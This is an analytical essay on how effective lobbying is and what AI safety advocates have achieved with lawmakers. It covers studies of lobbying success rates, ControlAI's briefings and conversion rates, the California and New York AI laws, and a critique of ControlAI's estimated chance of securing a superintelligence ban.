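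Citizen groups, the category closest to most AI safety organisations, had mildly encouraging results. Business faced a coalition of citizen groups with unions or professional associations on 16 issues and won nine of them. Unions did worse, winning two of the 11 issues on which they opposed business.

A reviewer for the Cato Institute noted that the sample centres on Congress and suggested that powerful groups may do better in agencies, where broad coalitions may not form against them. An agency official did play a prominent role in about 80% of the issues, but Baumgartner and colleagues accept that they may have missed lawsuits and small regulatory matters. Their finding on money is therefore a poor guide to whether AI companies could weaken a law after it passes, when an agency writes the detailed rules.

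### Old victories and missing issues

Baumgartner argues that researchers should not expect money to predict changes in policy in the first place, because existing policy already reflects past lobbying. His slides put the argument in two equations:

policy = power + chance

change in policy = change in power + chance.

The balance of power between groups hardly changes over a few years, so only chance determines which way policy goes. In the book's student loan example, banks collected fees on loans that the federal government guaranteed, so they were already doing well and needed only to prevent change.

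If this is right, we can infer little about the power of money from its weak link to policy change. The equations predict a weak link even if money decided all past policy. They don't fit AI well, because there has been little federal AI law for earlier lobbying to shape. But companies that would have to follow AI rules benefit from having none, so they have the advantage of defending existing policy without having won an earlier fight.

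Rich interests can also win by keeping a proposal from becoming an issue. A sample of what lobbyists work on cannot include proposals that never reached a lobbyist. *Who cares about the lobbying agenda?* (Kimball, Baumgartner and colleagues, 2012) compared the 98 issues with the problems Americans told pollsters were the country's most important, and found no resemblance. The public worried about crime, the economy and education, while the lobbying issues most often concerned health, the environment and transport. None of the 98 was about raising the minimum wage or expanding unemployment benefits.

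However, Kimball and colleagues found that people with high and low incomes had similar priorities, so the lobbying agenda did not match the concerns of affluent citizens either. It seems to reflect the concerns of organisations that can afford lobbyists. This is a serious bias, but it does not prove that anyone deliberately kept the minimum wage off the agenda. AI safety now faces a lower barrier to getting on that agenda than it did before, because funded groups lobby on the subject. All but six of the 98 issues had appeared in at least one bill, so the study's success rates are most relevant to proposals that have already appeared in a bill.

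#### Gilens and Page

In 2014 Martin Gilens and Benjamin Page published a study that seems to contradict Baumgartner's. They compared opinion polls on policy proposals with what the government later did. The government adopted about 18% of the proposals with little support among affluent Americans and about 45% of those with strong support. They also found that the positions of leading interest groups and industries predicted outcomes much better than general public opinion did.

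The Sunlight Foundation's *How the Lobbying Top Tier explains an influence paradox* tries to reconcile the two studies. It argues that Washington is so crowded that only organisations with dozens of lobbyists get noticed. Gilens and Page looked at these organisations, while Baumgartner's team looked at everyone. The 100 biggest business spenders accounted for 37% to 48% of all business lobbying expenditure from 1998 to 2012. But Baumgartner's team had tested a similar idea by counting how many of *Fortune* magazine's 25 most powerful lobbies were on each side of an issue, and the number had no relation to success. On 17 issues, lobbies from the list opposed one another.

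Part of the difference may simply reflect the fact that most proposals fail. A group that opposes most proposals will therefore usually appear to succeed, whether or not it had any effect.

The main criticism of Gilens and Page is that rich and middle-income Americans mostly want the same things. Kimball and colleagues cite research that found small differences of opinion between income groups, or none, except on social welfare. When a policy that both groups like becomes law, support from the affluent may not be the cause. The gap between 18% and 45% therefore shows that support among the affluent is correlated with success, but a good part of the gap may reflect support that other people share. The 45% is also relevant to advocates because it means that even proposals that affluent people strongly favoured failed more often than they passed.

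### Experiments on legislators

Success rates cannot show what would have happened without the lobbying. Researchers can find this out with experiments, by randomly choosing which legislators an advocate contacts and comparing them with the rest. These experiments usually measure the behaviour of individual legislators. *Does Lobbying Affect Bill Advancement?* (Butler and Miller, 2022) notes that few studies connect lobbying with the final outcome of bills.

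*The Limits of Lobbying* (Camp, Schwam-Baird and Zelizer, 2023) reports four experiments with three lobbyists in two state legislatures. The first, in a southern state in 2016, concerned 16 bills to help veterans. The researchers assigned 24 members of the lower house to a disabled veteran who had once interned there, and 29 to a staffer from the legislature's Veterans' Caucus. Both men gave the same information in person, and each legislator heard about four bills chosen at random. The veteran met 22 of his 24 legislators and the staffer met 25 of his 29.

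Legislators cosponsored a bill 16.3% of the time when nobody was due to brief them on it, compared with 13.5% for the veteran's briefings and 26.7% for the staffer's. Chance differences in which bills the staffer presented had inflated his result. After correcting for them, the researchers estimated his effect at about 4 percentage points. They concluded that legislators can learn from policy information but are cautious when it comes from lobbyists.

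That conclusion is plausible, but the experiment was too small to establish it. The veteran's 24 legislators, with four bills each, provide only 96 observations. A simple 95% confidence interval for his effect runs from a loss of 10 points to a gain of about 4, so he may have been as persuasive as the staffer. Only one person filled each role, so the experiment also cannot separate the effect of the job from that of the person holding it.

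The other three experiments took place in a northern state and used email. A college's lobbyist asked more than 200 legislators to tweet in support of two education programmes, and sent each of them a one-page research report on one of the two. In 2016, 2.9% of legislators tweeted in support of the programme without the report and 1.4% in support of the one with it. The lobbyist repeated this a year later, adding a copy by post, and the rates were 3.4% and 2.4%. Since every legislator received the request, these two experiments tested the effect of the report and not of the contact itself. In 2018 the president of a college association emailed 96 legislators and did not email another 100, and nobody in either group tweeted. No successes in 96 attempts suggests that the true success rate of such an email is below about 3%. The programmes were ordinary budget items and a tweet is a small commitment,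 so an advocate who emails strangers about an unfamiliar risk should not expect a much higher success rate.

Meeting people outside the office may work better. *Social Lobbying* (Grose and colleagues, 2022) reports an experiment that a lobbying firm conducted in a US state legislature. According to Camp and colleagues, taking a legislator's staffer to dinner raised the legislator's public support for an education budget item by 12 percentage points, while lobbying staffers in the capitol building had no such effect. The abstract of *Social Lobbying* describes the people lobbied as legislators, so there is some doubt about whether staffers or legislators went to dinner. The experiment involved only one firm and one issue, and an advocacy group that wants to copy it must get officials to accept the invitation and comply with the rules on gifts.

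Some experiments also suggest that contact from constituents can influence legislators. Camp and colleagues describe a 2020 experiment by Yan in which a phone call from an interest group's employee did not make state legislators more likely to support the group's bill, although calls from constituents may have done so. Daniel Bergan's 2009 study, which Butler and Miller cite as evidence that lobbying can affect what politicians do, found that emails from supporters of a workplace smoking ban won votes from New Hampshire legislators. In 2015 he and Richard Cole reported that calls from constituents in Michigan raised the chance of a legislator supporting a bill by about 12 percentage points. Each of Bergan's experiments covered one bill in one state. These studies suggest that advocates may achieve more by organising a legislator's constituents than by calling the office themselves, provided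 that enough constituents care about AI to call.

AI safety advocates sometimes point instead to deep canvassing, in which canvassers hold long conversations with voters, listen without judging and exchange personal stories. In 2020 Joshua Kalla and David Broockman reported that such conversations reduced hostile attitudes towards unauthorised immigrants by about 0.08 standard deviations for at least four months. Conversations that used arguments alone had no effect. If half of voters supported some policy, a shift of 0.08 standard deviations would equal about 4 percentage points. The staffer's briefings in the southern legislature had a similar effect, about 0.11 standard deviations. But a legislator who cosponsors a bill takes a public position, which is riskier than answering a survey in private. The canvassing result is good evidence that conversations can have small, lasting effects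 on attitudes, but it tells us little about officials or AI.

### A base rate for a new AI law

Suppose an advocate belongs to a coalition that wants Congress to pass a substantial new AI law within four years. The calculation below starts with the share of Baumgartner's 98 issues on which policy changed and adjusts it step by step.

| Step | Calculation | Chance | How uncertain it is |
|---|---|---|---|
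| Policy changes in some way | 40 of 98 issues | 41% | Sampling error alone allows 31% to 51% |
| This coalition gets some change | 40 of 130 challengers | 31% | Assumes one winner for each changed issue |
| The change is significant | 27 of 130 challengers | 21% | Depends on the researchers' judgement of "significant" |
| The proposal must become a statute and is less developed than most | × ½ | 10% | A guess, and any factor from ¼ to 1 is defensible, giving 5% to 21% |
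| The administration actively defends existing policy | × 0.6 | 6% | Rests on 18 issues, and with the previous step gives 3% to 13% |

There are two reasons for the factor of ½. Some of the significant changes in the sample came through regulations or executive orders, but this advocate wants a law. Lobbyists also choose issues they think have some chance of success, whereas a campaign driven by the size of a risk may choose a proposal with very little. A factor closer to 1 is better for a coalition that already has a bill and committed sponsors. The table has no deduction for the new powers an AI law would give the government, because Baumgartner and colleagues found change equally likely whether or not a proposal included new powers.

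The last row applies only if the administration opposes the proposal. It did so on 18 of the 98 issues, and significant change followed within four years on three of those 18. That is 17%, compared with 28% of all issues, and the ratio of the two rates is the factor of 0.6. One of the three changes came only after a new president had reversed the previous president's position, and without it the factor would be 0.4. If an advocate expects the White House to stay neutral, the estimate remains 10%.

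The 10% estimate could be too low, because AI now gets far more coverage than most of the 98 issues did. Policy changed on 19 of the 34 issues that had received the most attention from the media and government, and on 21 of the other 64. However, the researchers compared four levels of attention and found no statistically significant difference, and they suspect that journalists follow issues on which policy is already likely to change. The data are also more than 20 years old. They come from one country's federal government, so a forecast for California or the European Union would need its own reference class.

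All of these percentages describe the coalition's chance of getting a law, which is larger than any one advocate's influence on that chance. If an advocate briefed 50 legislators as effectively as the caucus staffer did, an effect of 4 percentage points would produce two additional supporters. Two supporters rarely decide whether a bill passes, although they could if one of them chaired the right committee.

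## What have AI safety advocates achieved when they approached lawmakers?

AI safety advocates have met with lawmakers and their staff hundreds of times, and in Britain they have won more than a hundred public endorsements. They have had less success with legislation. Two American states have passed AI safety laws with their help, but by September 2026 neither Congress nor the British Parliament had passed the kind of law they want. Most of these counts come from the advocates themselves, sometimes in fundraising appeals, so it matters what each count includes.

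### Two months in Congress

*Speaking to Congressional staffers about AI risk* is the most detailed early account. It describes 50 to 70 meetings that Akash held in May and June 2023, when he had almost no policy experience. He worked on AI governance at the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit that was about to publish a one-sentence statement saying that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. Before going to Washington he consulted 10 to 20 people in the field, and one prominent person told him not to go.

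He got most of his meetings by sending a mass email to staffers who worked on technology policy. The short email described his employer in a line or two and mentioned that he was preparing comments on AI accountability for a federal agency. The number of replies impressed him, but he does not say how many emails he sent, so nobody can calculate the share of offices that agreed to meet. He doubts that he could have got so many meetings on any other subject.

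Most of the people he met were legislative assistants or legislative correspondents, who rank below an office's chief of staff and legislative director. Most had no firm opinion on extinction, though he had expected them to dismiss it as science fiction. They wanted to ask basic questions, such as what a large language model is. Many seemed worried about extinction but had no plans to work on it, and were glad that someone else was.

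About 10% of the offices Akash met with were considering introducing AI legislation or playing a central part in someone else's. Staffers introduced him to two members of Congress. He also identified about four staffers, three Democrats and one Republican, who cared a lot about extinction risk and were well placed to help with a bill. That is 6% to 8% of his meetings. He thinks finding these staffers was probably most of what the trip achieved.

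His experience is weak evidence of how Congress would react to a proposal to ban superintelligence. He usually presented loss of control as one of several global security risks. He had no draft bill, although staffers often asked for one. He also arrived when few offices had taken a position on AI, and he did not expect them to stay that open indefinitely.

### The Center for AI Policy

Akash introduced several of the friendly staffers to the founder of the Center for AI Policy, the advocacy group that Jason Green-Lowe later directed. The Center started in June 2023 with four volunteers, none of whom had worked in politics. It averaged about six full-time staff and reached ten only in January 2025. By Green-Lowe's count, it had 406 congressional meetings, 20 events and 46 mainstream press appearances in less than two years. The Center tried to see most of the staffers responsible for AI about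 once a quarter, so the meetings include many repeat visits.

The Center's clearest results were changes to three bills, or roughly one accepted edit for every 135 meetings. Senior members' offices accepted edits that, for example, would have given a safety office more power or protected its officials' financial independence. None of the three bills passed, which Green-Lowe blames on an unusually unproductive Congress. Green-Lowe does not name the members' offices because doing so would breach Washington's norms. Outsiders therefore cannot check the claim or ask those offices whether they would have made the changes anyway.

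The Center also endorsed about a dozen bills, and three of the sponsoring offices quoted it in their press releases. It was the only organisation listed as supporting the Nucleic Acid Screening Act, which would have provided $5 million to develop ways for companies that sell synthetic DNA to check their customers. Green-Lowe was dismayed that nobody else endorsed such an uncontroversial bill. The Center backed two candidates who had pledged to promote AI safety. One of them, the New Jersey Republican Tom Kean Jr., later wrote to AI companies' chief executives about their safety commitments, in language that partly echoed the Center's survey of candidates. The similar wording is better evidence of influence than a count of meetings, though a letter does not oblige a company to do anything.

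The Center closed in 2025 when it ran out of money. It had made mistakes, such as hiring too quickly and putting people in jobs that did not suit them, and two of its founding team left early. But its failure to get a law passed is weak evidence about the quality of its work, because policy also did not change within two years on most of the issues that Baumgartner and colleagues followed, although many of the lobbyists had far more money and experience.

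### ControlAI's statement

ControlAI has kept the fullest public record of any of these groups. It began approaching British lawmakers in late 2024 with no parliamentary contacts. *What We Learned from Briefing 70+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI*, by García Martínez, reports that in roughly the first six months she and her colleagues briefed more than 70 members of the House of Commons, the House of Lords and the devolved legislatures of Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland. She first looked for lawmakers interested in AI, but this was slow, and cold emails worked better than she expected.

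She estimated that 80% to 85% of the lawmakers were only somewhat familiar with AI, mostly from using chatbots for simple tasks. She usually began with the Center for AI Safety's statement and its list of signatories, because a claim about extinction was more credible from Nobel laureates and the heads of AI companies than from her. When some lawmakers replied that the companies were exaggerating to attract investment, she pointed to scientists such as Geoffrey Hinton, who had left Google to speak about the risks, and to employees who had given up valuable shares. Another lawmaker assumed that a company's board would stop any project that was too dangerous.

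At the end, García Martínez asked each lawmaker to support ControlAI's statement in public, and one in three did. She had been warned that no lawmaker would sign something so strongly worded. She treats signatures as better evidence than compliments, since lawmakers are usually polite to visitors whatever they think.

ControlAI's *Campaign Statement* reports that Nobel laureates, scientists and chief executives consider "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI" a global priority. It praises specialised AI but warns that superintelligent systems "would compromise national and global security". It asks Britain to deliver "on its promise to introduce binding regulation on the most powerful AI systems".

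The statement does not ask for a ban, so a lawmaker who favours a licensing system or mandatory safety tests could sign it. Its sentence about extinction reports what other people have said, so a signature does not prove that the signatory agrees with them. The promise of binding regulation was in the Labour Party's 2024 manifesto, which made signing easier for Labour members. Signing still means taking a public position on an unfamiliar subject, and the signatories include a former minister for AI, Viscount Camrose, and a former defence secretary, Lord Browne.

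The totals have grown, though they do not all count the same thing.

| Date | Lawmakers briefed | Public supporters |
|---|---|---|
| Mid-May 2025 | More than 70 in the UK | About a third of those briefed |
| January 2026 | More than 200 in all countries | More than 110 in the UK |
| March 2026 | 279 in all countries | More than 110 in the UK |
| Early May 2026 | More than 160 meetings in the UK | 125 in the UK |
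| August 2026 | More than 400 in four countries | More than 125 in the UK and more than 30 in Canada |

*ControlAI's 2025 Impact Report* (Andrea, 2026) gives the January and March figures, *How effective is ControlAI's parliamentary outreach?* (lgonza) gives the May figures, and ControlAI's *Superintelligent AI* gives the August totals. The number of British supporters hardly changed between May and August. ControlAI may have updated its website late, or it may have turned to other goals, since by then it was also asking supporters to speak in debates and sponsor legislation.

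### What the conversion rates mean

ControlAI's conversion rate, the share of briefed lawmakers who went on to sign, rose from one in three to about one in two. ControlAI had briefed about 150 to 160 British lawmakers when it had 110 supporters, fewer than the 220 that a rate of one in two would imply.

lgonza gives ControlAI's success rate for meetings as 48.5% and notes that it excludes lawmakers who signed without a meeting, for instance by email, and those who agreed before the meeting started. If 160 lawmakers had one meeting each, that rate would produce about 78 signatures, so roughly 47 of the 125 supporters must have signed in some other way. Emails from constituents account for an estimated 5 to 10 of them. Alfour's figures of 112 supporters and 150 briefings could therefore be mistaken for a success rate of 75% per briefing.

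The signing rate rose more than the overall totals suggest. About 23 of the first 70 lawmakers briefed had signed, or a third. If 78 of 160 had signed by May 2026, about 55 signatures were added over the next 90 briefings, or 61%. The advisers may have become more persuasive, and each new supporter probably made it safer for the next lawmaker to sign. The true improvement is smaller if some of those 55 lawmakers were briefed in the first six months and signed later.

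ControlAI also counts public declarations, which are statements by individual lawmakers it had already briefed that explicitly mention extinction risk from AI or preventing superintelligence. It had recorded 21 in Britain by spring 2026, or about one for every eight of the roughly 160 lawmakers it had briefed (the incorrect total of 220 would give about one in ten). One person can make several declarations, so the share of briefed lawmakers who spoke out may be lower than one in eight. The count also doesn't show that the briefings caused the declarations.

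These rates exclude lawmakers who ignored ControlAI's emails. Andrea says the British campaign started with cold outreach to all lawmakers. Roughly 1,700 people sit in Parliament and the three devolved legislatures, which allows a rough estimate of the rate for the whole sequence, starting from cold outreach.

| Stage reached in Britain by May 2026 | Number | Share of about 1,700 lawmakers |
|---|---|---|
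| Met ControlAI | About 160 | 9% |
| Signed the statement | 125 | 7% |
| Made a public declaration after a briefing | 21 at most | 1% |

A new group that emails a whole legislature should therefore expect support closer to 7% than to 50% after 16 months. The 9% is not a pure response rate, because García Martínez followed up persistently and asked the lawmakers she met for introductions. lgonza says the signatories are 8.9% of all parliamentarians, which implies a total of about 1,400. That is roughly the size of the two Westminster chambers, but 32 of the 125 signatories sit in the devolved legislatures. The other 93 are between 6% and 7% of Westminster's members.

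### Was this fast?

lgonza compares ControlAI with eight other British campaigns and concludes that it recruited lawmakers at or near the fastest rate among them, with about three advisers working on Parliament. The comparison comes from members of Torchbearer Community, a group that some ControlAI staff helped to found, and ControlAI commented on a draft. The authors disclose this and chose relatively successful campaigns as comparators, which makes the test harder for ControlAI.

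The campaign most similar to ControlAI's is Zero Hour, which asks members of Parliament to support a climate and nature bill. It gained 246 supporters in about five and a half years, or 45 a year, while ControlAI gained 125 in 16 months, or 94 a year. ControlAI's result is impressive for its size, but it was not the fastest campaign in the House of Commons, the chamber that matters most for legislation. The People's Pledge, which campaigned for a referendum on membership of the European Union, recruited 87 members of the Commons in about 12 months. ControlAI's 93 supporters at Westminster were split almost equally between the two chambers, so it had recruited fewer than 50 members of the Commons in 16 months. The People's Pledge had well-connected leaders and existing public support, whereas ControlAI was raising a subject that most lawmakers had never heard of.

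Friends of the Earth's Big Ask went further than either. It persuaded about 200,000 people to write to their representatives and built a coalition of more than 100 organisations. Parliament passed the Climate Change Act three and a half years after the campaign began. By that standard ControlAI is still at an early stage, and it is too soon to tell from its 125 signatures whether it will succeed.

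ControlAI has also had much less contact with ministers than the companies it wants to regulate. Ministers control most of the legislative timetable in Britain, so a campaign that wins over ordinary members of Parliament can still fail to get a vote. Between late 2024 and the end of 2025, lgonza counts at least 530 ministerial meetings on AI with industry or its allies, and about one with ControlAI. At the department responsible for AI policy, industry had almost nine meetings for every one with anyone else. The imbalance is similar in Brussels, where *The current bottleneck is political will, not research* cites a count of 97 meetings on AI held by senior European Commission officials in 2023, 84 with industry and 12 with civil society.

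### From signatures to a bill

In March 2026 Alex Sobel, a Labour member who had signed the statement, proposed an amendment to a government cybersecurity bill, which ControlAI had helped draft. The amendment would let a minister order the shutdown of data centres or AI systems in a severe emergency, and require a report on what could cause such an emergency, including the development of superintelligence. Eleven members from Labour, the Conservatives and Plaid Cymru co-sponsored it. Supporters had also secured two House of Lords debates on superintelligence. *Should AI be formally recognized as a national and global security threat?* (Ahmed, July 2026) described Baroness Berger, another signatory, as leading the campaign with ControlAI for that recognition.

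Sobel went much further on 8 September 2026, when he introduced a bill to ban superintelligence. According to Mynet's *Yapay zekâda işler ciddileşti! “Çernobil boyutunda felaket” uyarısı geldi*, the bill would let the government monitor and restrict systems that might lead to superintelligence, and would require it to seek a global treaty. ControlAI wrote the text, and Sobel introduced it as a private member's bill, which is a bill from an individual member and not from the government. Pinsent Masons' *Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI* notes that such bills rarely become law because Parliament gives them little time.

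A week later, more than 70 members of the two chambers, about 5% of the total, asked the prime minister, Andy Burnham, to support the bill. The government answered that a ban was not the right approach (Stan, 2026, *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no*). The request is much better evidence of support for a ban than the 125 signatures on the earlier statement. ControlAI has therefore shown that a small staff can get a ban onto Parliament's agenda in under two years, but it has not persuaded the people who decide whether the bill gets parliamentary time.

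### Canada and the United States

ControlAI's results in Canada suggest that its method does not depend on experienced lobbyists. One employee who was new to policy briefed 89 lawmakers in about half a year, or roughly 15 a month. In Britain, three advisers had about 160 meetings in 16 months, or three to four a month each. The comparison is somewhat unfair to the British advisers, who often worked in pairs and also spent time on debates and amendments. The Canadian employee could also point to dozens of British supporters from the start.

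Canadian parliamentary committees later held several hearings on AI risk, where ControlAI staff and other advocates gave evidence. More than 30 Canadian lawmakers now support ControlAI's campaign. The employee had briefed about 100 lawmakers by spring 2026, so without further briefings the conversion rate would be about 30%, similar to the early rate in Britain. There have probably been more briefings since then, which would make the rate lower. Canada is a useful second case, but one employee's success is not enough to predict how well ten more employees would do.

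In the United States, ControlAI reported meeting 18 members of Congress and more than 90 congressional offices in five months with about one staff member. lgonza gives the same numbers for about nine months and 1.2 full-time staff. The pace was therefore between 10 and 18 offices a month, a difference that matters to a funder estimating how many meetings another employee would add. ControlAI reached about 17% of the 535 voting members' offices and spoke in person with about 3% of the members. It has not published a conversion rate for Congress, so the American figures measure only access.

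ControlAI's work there has since moved on to legislation. In *Superintelligent AI is an extinction risk. We must ban it*, ControlAI's founder, Miotti, says the group has shared a draft ban with offices in both parties. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar have announced their own bill, with advice from ControlAI. *The Growing Push to Ban Superintelligent AI* (Perrigo, 2026) links the British and American bills to growing fears that AI systems will escape human control. Mynet reports that neither bill is likely to pass. Sanders is an independent and Casar a Democrat, while Republicans control Congress and the White House opposes this kind of regulation. ControlAI estimates that even with $50 million a year, it would have only about a 10% chance of securing an international ban.

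#### Who persuaded the forty members of Congress?

By mid-2026, 40 members of Congress had publicly discussed loss of control or artificial general intelligence, according to a count that Segerie cites. The count includes any public discussion, whatever prompted it, so it does not show how many members spoke out because of advocates. ControlAI had met 18 members by that spring, so at least 22 of the 40 had spoken out without such a meeting. Some may have heard from their staff or from another advocacy group, and others may have reacted to ChatGPT, constituents or the news.

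Comparing the dates of members' first statements with the dates of their briefings would help, but it would not rule out that advocates get meetings with members who are already becoming interested. ControlAI could rule this out with an experiment. It would like to brief every member of Congress but cannot see them all at once, so it could brief them in random order. If members briefed early then spoke out more often than those still waiting, that would be good evidence of influence. This would have few drawbacks, although advocates could not choose to start with the most promising offices.

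### SB-1047 and SB-53

Advocates have had their clearest legislative results in the states. The lobbying arm of the Center for AI Safety was an official sponsor of California's SB-1047, a role the state opens to outside organisations. OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed the bill, but both chambers passed it comfortably. Governor Newsom vetoed it on 29 September 2024. He argued that it singled out the largest and most expensive models even though smaller ones could be just as dangerous, and that it could give the public a false sense of security.

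Newsom announced the same day that a group of experts, including the computer scientist Fei-Fei Li, would help the state develop its own approach. The panel published its final report in June 2025. In July Wiener amended SB-53 to require developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents. Until then, the bill had mainly protected whistleblowers and proposed a public computing cluster. Newsom signed it on 29 September 2025, exactly a year after the veto. Companies that break the law face fines of up to $1 million per violation.

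80,000 Hours credits advocates with a crucial role in this law, but several others have a reasonable claim.

| Possible claimant | What they did | What remains uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| Encode AI, the Secure AI Project and Economic Security Action California | Officially sponsored SB-53 and lobbied for it | Whether it would have passed with less organised support |
| Scott Wiener | Wrote both bills and accepted a weaker version after the veto | Whether another legislator would have tried again |
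| The governor's panel | Recommended transparency, incident reporting and protection for whistleblowers | Whether Newsom would have set it up without SB-1047 |
| Anthropic | Endorsed SB-53 three weeks before Newsom signed it | Whether the endorsement affected his decision |

More than one of these contributions may have been necessary. Suppose SB-53 had a 60% chance of becoming law with both the advocacy groups and the panel, but only a 10% chance if either had been missing. The groups and the panel could each truthfully claim to have raised the chance by 50 percentage points. Those claims add up to 100 points, although the law had only a 60% chance of passing. A funder who adds up such claims, even accurate ones, will overestimate what advocacy achieves.

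The best argument for the advocates' influence is that SB-1047, though vetoed, helped bring about SB-53. Newsom announced the expert panel's work when he vetoed SB-1047, and the panel's recommendations became the basis of SB-53. He would have had less reason to ask for them if SB-1047 had never reached his desk, but he might have set up a similar panel anyway, since he had already ordered state agencies to study generative AI in 2023. Advocates can show that they sponsored both bills and that the first led to the panel, but not how likely a transparency law would have been without them. Any published estimate of that chance is only a judgement.

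### New York's RAISE Act

In June 2025, New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act, sponsored by Assembly member Alex Bores and State Senator Andrew Gounardes. The bill was tougher than SB-53 in some respects. It would have barred developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, and allowed fines of up to $10 million for a first violation.

Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill in December, after legislators agreed to amendments that made it much more like California's law. The amendments removed the ban on releasing dangerous models and lowered the maximum fine for a first violation to $1 million. Developers still have to report serious incidents within 72 hours, and a new state office will oversee the developers. As in California, advocates got a law after the governor had removed the provisions that would have restricted companies most.

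These two laws are too few to give a success rate. Both also come from large states with Democratic governors and legislatures. New York's law followed California's by less than three months, and Hochul could point to California's as a model, so New York is not an independent test.

### The defeat of the federal moratorium

A proposal from House Republicans might have made both laws unenforceable. In May 2025 the House passed a budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing most AI regulation for ten years. The Senate rewrote the provision to link it to federal money for broadband, and Senators Marsha Blackburn and Ted Cruz briefly agreed on a five-year version. Blackburn then withdrew her support and proposed removing the provision, which the Senate did on 1 July by 99 votes to 1.

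AI safety groups had campaigned against the moratorium, but they were a small part of the opposition. Forty state attorneys general and 17 Republican governors objected to it, as did children's safety organisations. Blackburn was particularly concerned about protecting children and Tennessee's musicians. The lopsided vote exaggerates how strongly the Senate opposed the moratorium, because even Cruz, its main supporter, voted to remove it once the compromise had collapsed. Safety groups may have helped inform the other opponents, but there is little evidence that the moratorium would have survived without the safety groups' involvement.

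The moratorium's defeat is also less surprising than the passage of a new law would be, because its opponents were defending existing policy. Its supporters tried again in late 2025, when Republican leaders sought to add a similar provision to the annual defence bill. After that attempt failed, President Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court.

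## How do advocates and forecasters put a number on an unprecedented campaign?

No international ban on artificial superintelligence (ASI) exists, and there is no set of similar campaigns from which to calculate a success rate. ControlAI nevertheless gave donors estimates in *Preventing extinction from ASI on a $50M yearly budget*, where Miotti, Amadori and Alfour put the group's chance of securing a ban at about 10% with $50 million a year and about 30% with $500 million a year. They call the smaller budget a long shot and the larger one "good odds".

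The 10% estimate has no deadline, though the authors hope for a ban "in the next few years." One reader asked whether it referred to a single year of funding or several, which matters to a donor because five years would cost $250 million. The authors also say the necessary budget could be anywhere from $30 million to $80 million a year.

They think this could be enough because almost nobody wants to die, whatever their party or income. Campaigns on abortion or marijuana are expensive because each side has to outspend the other, and they expect less resistance to a campaign against extinction. Their own examples don't support their claim that $50 million is at least ten times smaller than the budgets of other major political campaigns. They put 2024 spending at roughly $400 million on abortion and $185 million on marijuana legalisation, and spending on Proposition 22, a California ballot measure,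 at $220 million. Those totals are about four to eight times as large as $50 million, and ControlAI would need its budget every year.

### Six barriers and a guess

In a footnote, the authors list the main barriers they considered. For a ban to happen:

1. ControlAI must keep a good internal culture while growing extremely fast.
2. Its cautious estimates of what money buys, such as advertising views per dollar, must hold.
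3. Its approach must work at about $50 million a year, and it must be able to keep raising that much if a ban takes longer than a year.
4. The issue must become one of the ten most prominent in the United States and in two or three other major countries.
5. The governments that champion a ban must act on a sound understanding of the risk, without public debate becoming distracted or confused.
6. The major powers, including the United States and China, must join the ban and try to enforce it worldwide. Failing that, the countries behind it must be strong enough to deter everyone else.

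The authors do not publish a probability for any of these barriers, and they say the totals came "mostly by gut feeling". In the online discussion of the post, one of them explained that he and Miotti had guessed separately and both arrived at numbers close to 10% and 30%. He had started by giving each barrier a probability, assuming that the campaign had passed the earlier ones. He came to distrust this method because a forecaster can make the product as small as he likes by adding barriers. He went back to an intuitive guess, which by then was somewhat lower than it would have been at the start. He could not say how Miotti had reached his guess.

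The agreement between the two guesses is weak evidence that they are right. Colleagues who planned the same campaign and heard about the same meetings would probably agree even if they were both far too optimistic.

The 10% already allows for the risk that ControlAI runs out of money, so a donor who could guarantee several years of funding should expect a somewhat higher chance. A budget of $500 million would make some barriers on the list easier to overcome but the first one harder, because ControlAI would have to grow even faster.

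### The demand for a forecasting record

The post's original title put the chance of a ban at 10% for $50 million a year. One reader thought the authors were "enormously overestimating" their chances, asked for a forecasting record that would justify trusting them, and suggested they start building one if they had none. Others complained that the title was based on a footnote about gut feeling, and that the post didn't explain why the larger budget would give a 30% chance and not 3% or 0.3%.

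Defenders answered that people on the forum routinely express their confidence as gut-level probabilities. One of them doubted that success in prediction markets had much to do with running a charity or forecasting its results, and pointed out that a dishonest person could fake a record by opening several accounts. But the critic had not asked for success in prediction markets, and would have accepted annual reports showing that ControlAI's forecasts of its own costs and results were usually accurate.

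The author who had described the method replied that any model of something as chaotic as public opinion ultimately depends on guesses, however structured it is. ControlAI still changed the title to one that mentions the budget but not the probability, which remains in the text.

The critics had the better argument. A gut probability is a reasonable way to express confidence, but a donor learns more from it about the author than about the campaign. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) observes that, inside an AI company, a 10% chance of catastrophe can be shorthand for enormous uncertainty. ControlAI's 10% may likewise mean "unlikely, but well worth trying", in which case a donor who puts it into a spreadsheet is treating it as more exact than ControlAI intended.

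Whether the ban happens will hardly settle who was right. Suppose a sceptic puts the chance at 1%, compared with ControlAI's 10%. If no ban comes, the sceptic gave that outcome a 99% chance and ControlAI gave it 90%, so the result favours the sceptic by a factor of only 1.1. A track record therefore has to come from forecasts of smaller events.

The post contains several predictions that people could check if ControlAI got $50 million. The group expects to expand its base of supporters from 180,000 email subscribers to 2 million people within a year. It would also hire about 18 advocates for Congress, who would in principle have time to meet every member within three to six months. At ControlAI's early pace of 18 members in five months for about one employee, 18 advocates would need about eight months to meet all 535 members in person, and longer if the first 18 members were the easiest to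 reach. The post acknowledges that the advocates might spend much of their time with staffers instead. When asked about hiring a third, fourth or fifth employee, ControlAI predicted that each would get at least as many meetings as its current staff had at the same stage, which it can test without the $50 million.

### What six steps imply

The published estimates are totals, with no figures for the individual barriers. If the chance of passing each barrier, given success at the earlier ones, is p, the chance of passing all six is p⁶, so the p required for a given total is its sixth root.

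| Chance at each barrier | Chance of passing all six |
|---|---|
| 50% | 1.6% |
| 60% | 5% |
| 68% | 10% |
| 75% | 18% |
| 82% | 30% |
| 90% | 53% |

Few people could say with confidence whether the chance of clearing a barrier such as "public debate stays focused" is 60% or 75%. Yet raising all six chances from 60% to 75% nearly quadruples the overall probability.

The barriers are unlikely to be equally hard. If the campaign had a 90% chance at each of the first five, a 17% chance at the last would also give an overall chance of 10%. That split seems more realistic, because getting the United States and China to enforce a ban is much harder than preserving an office culture. It is also worse for donors, because money buys staff and advertisements but may do little to change the Chinese government's mind.

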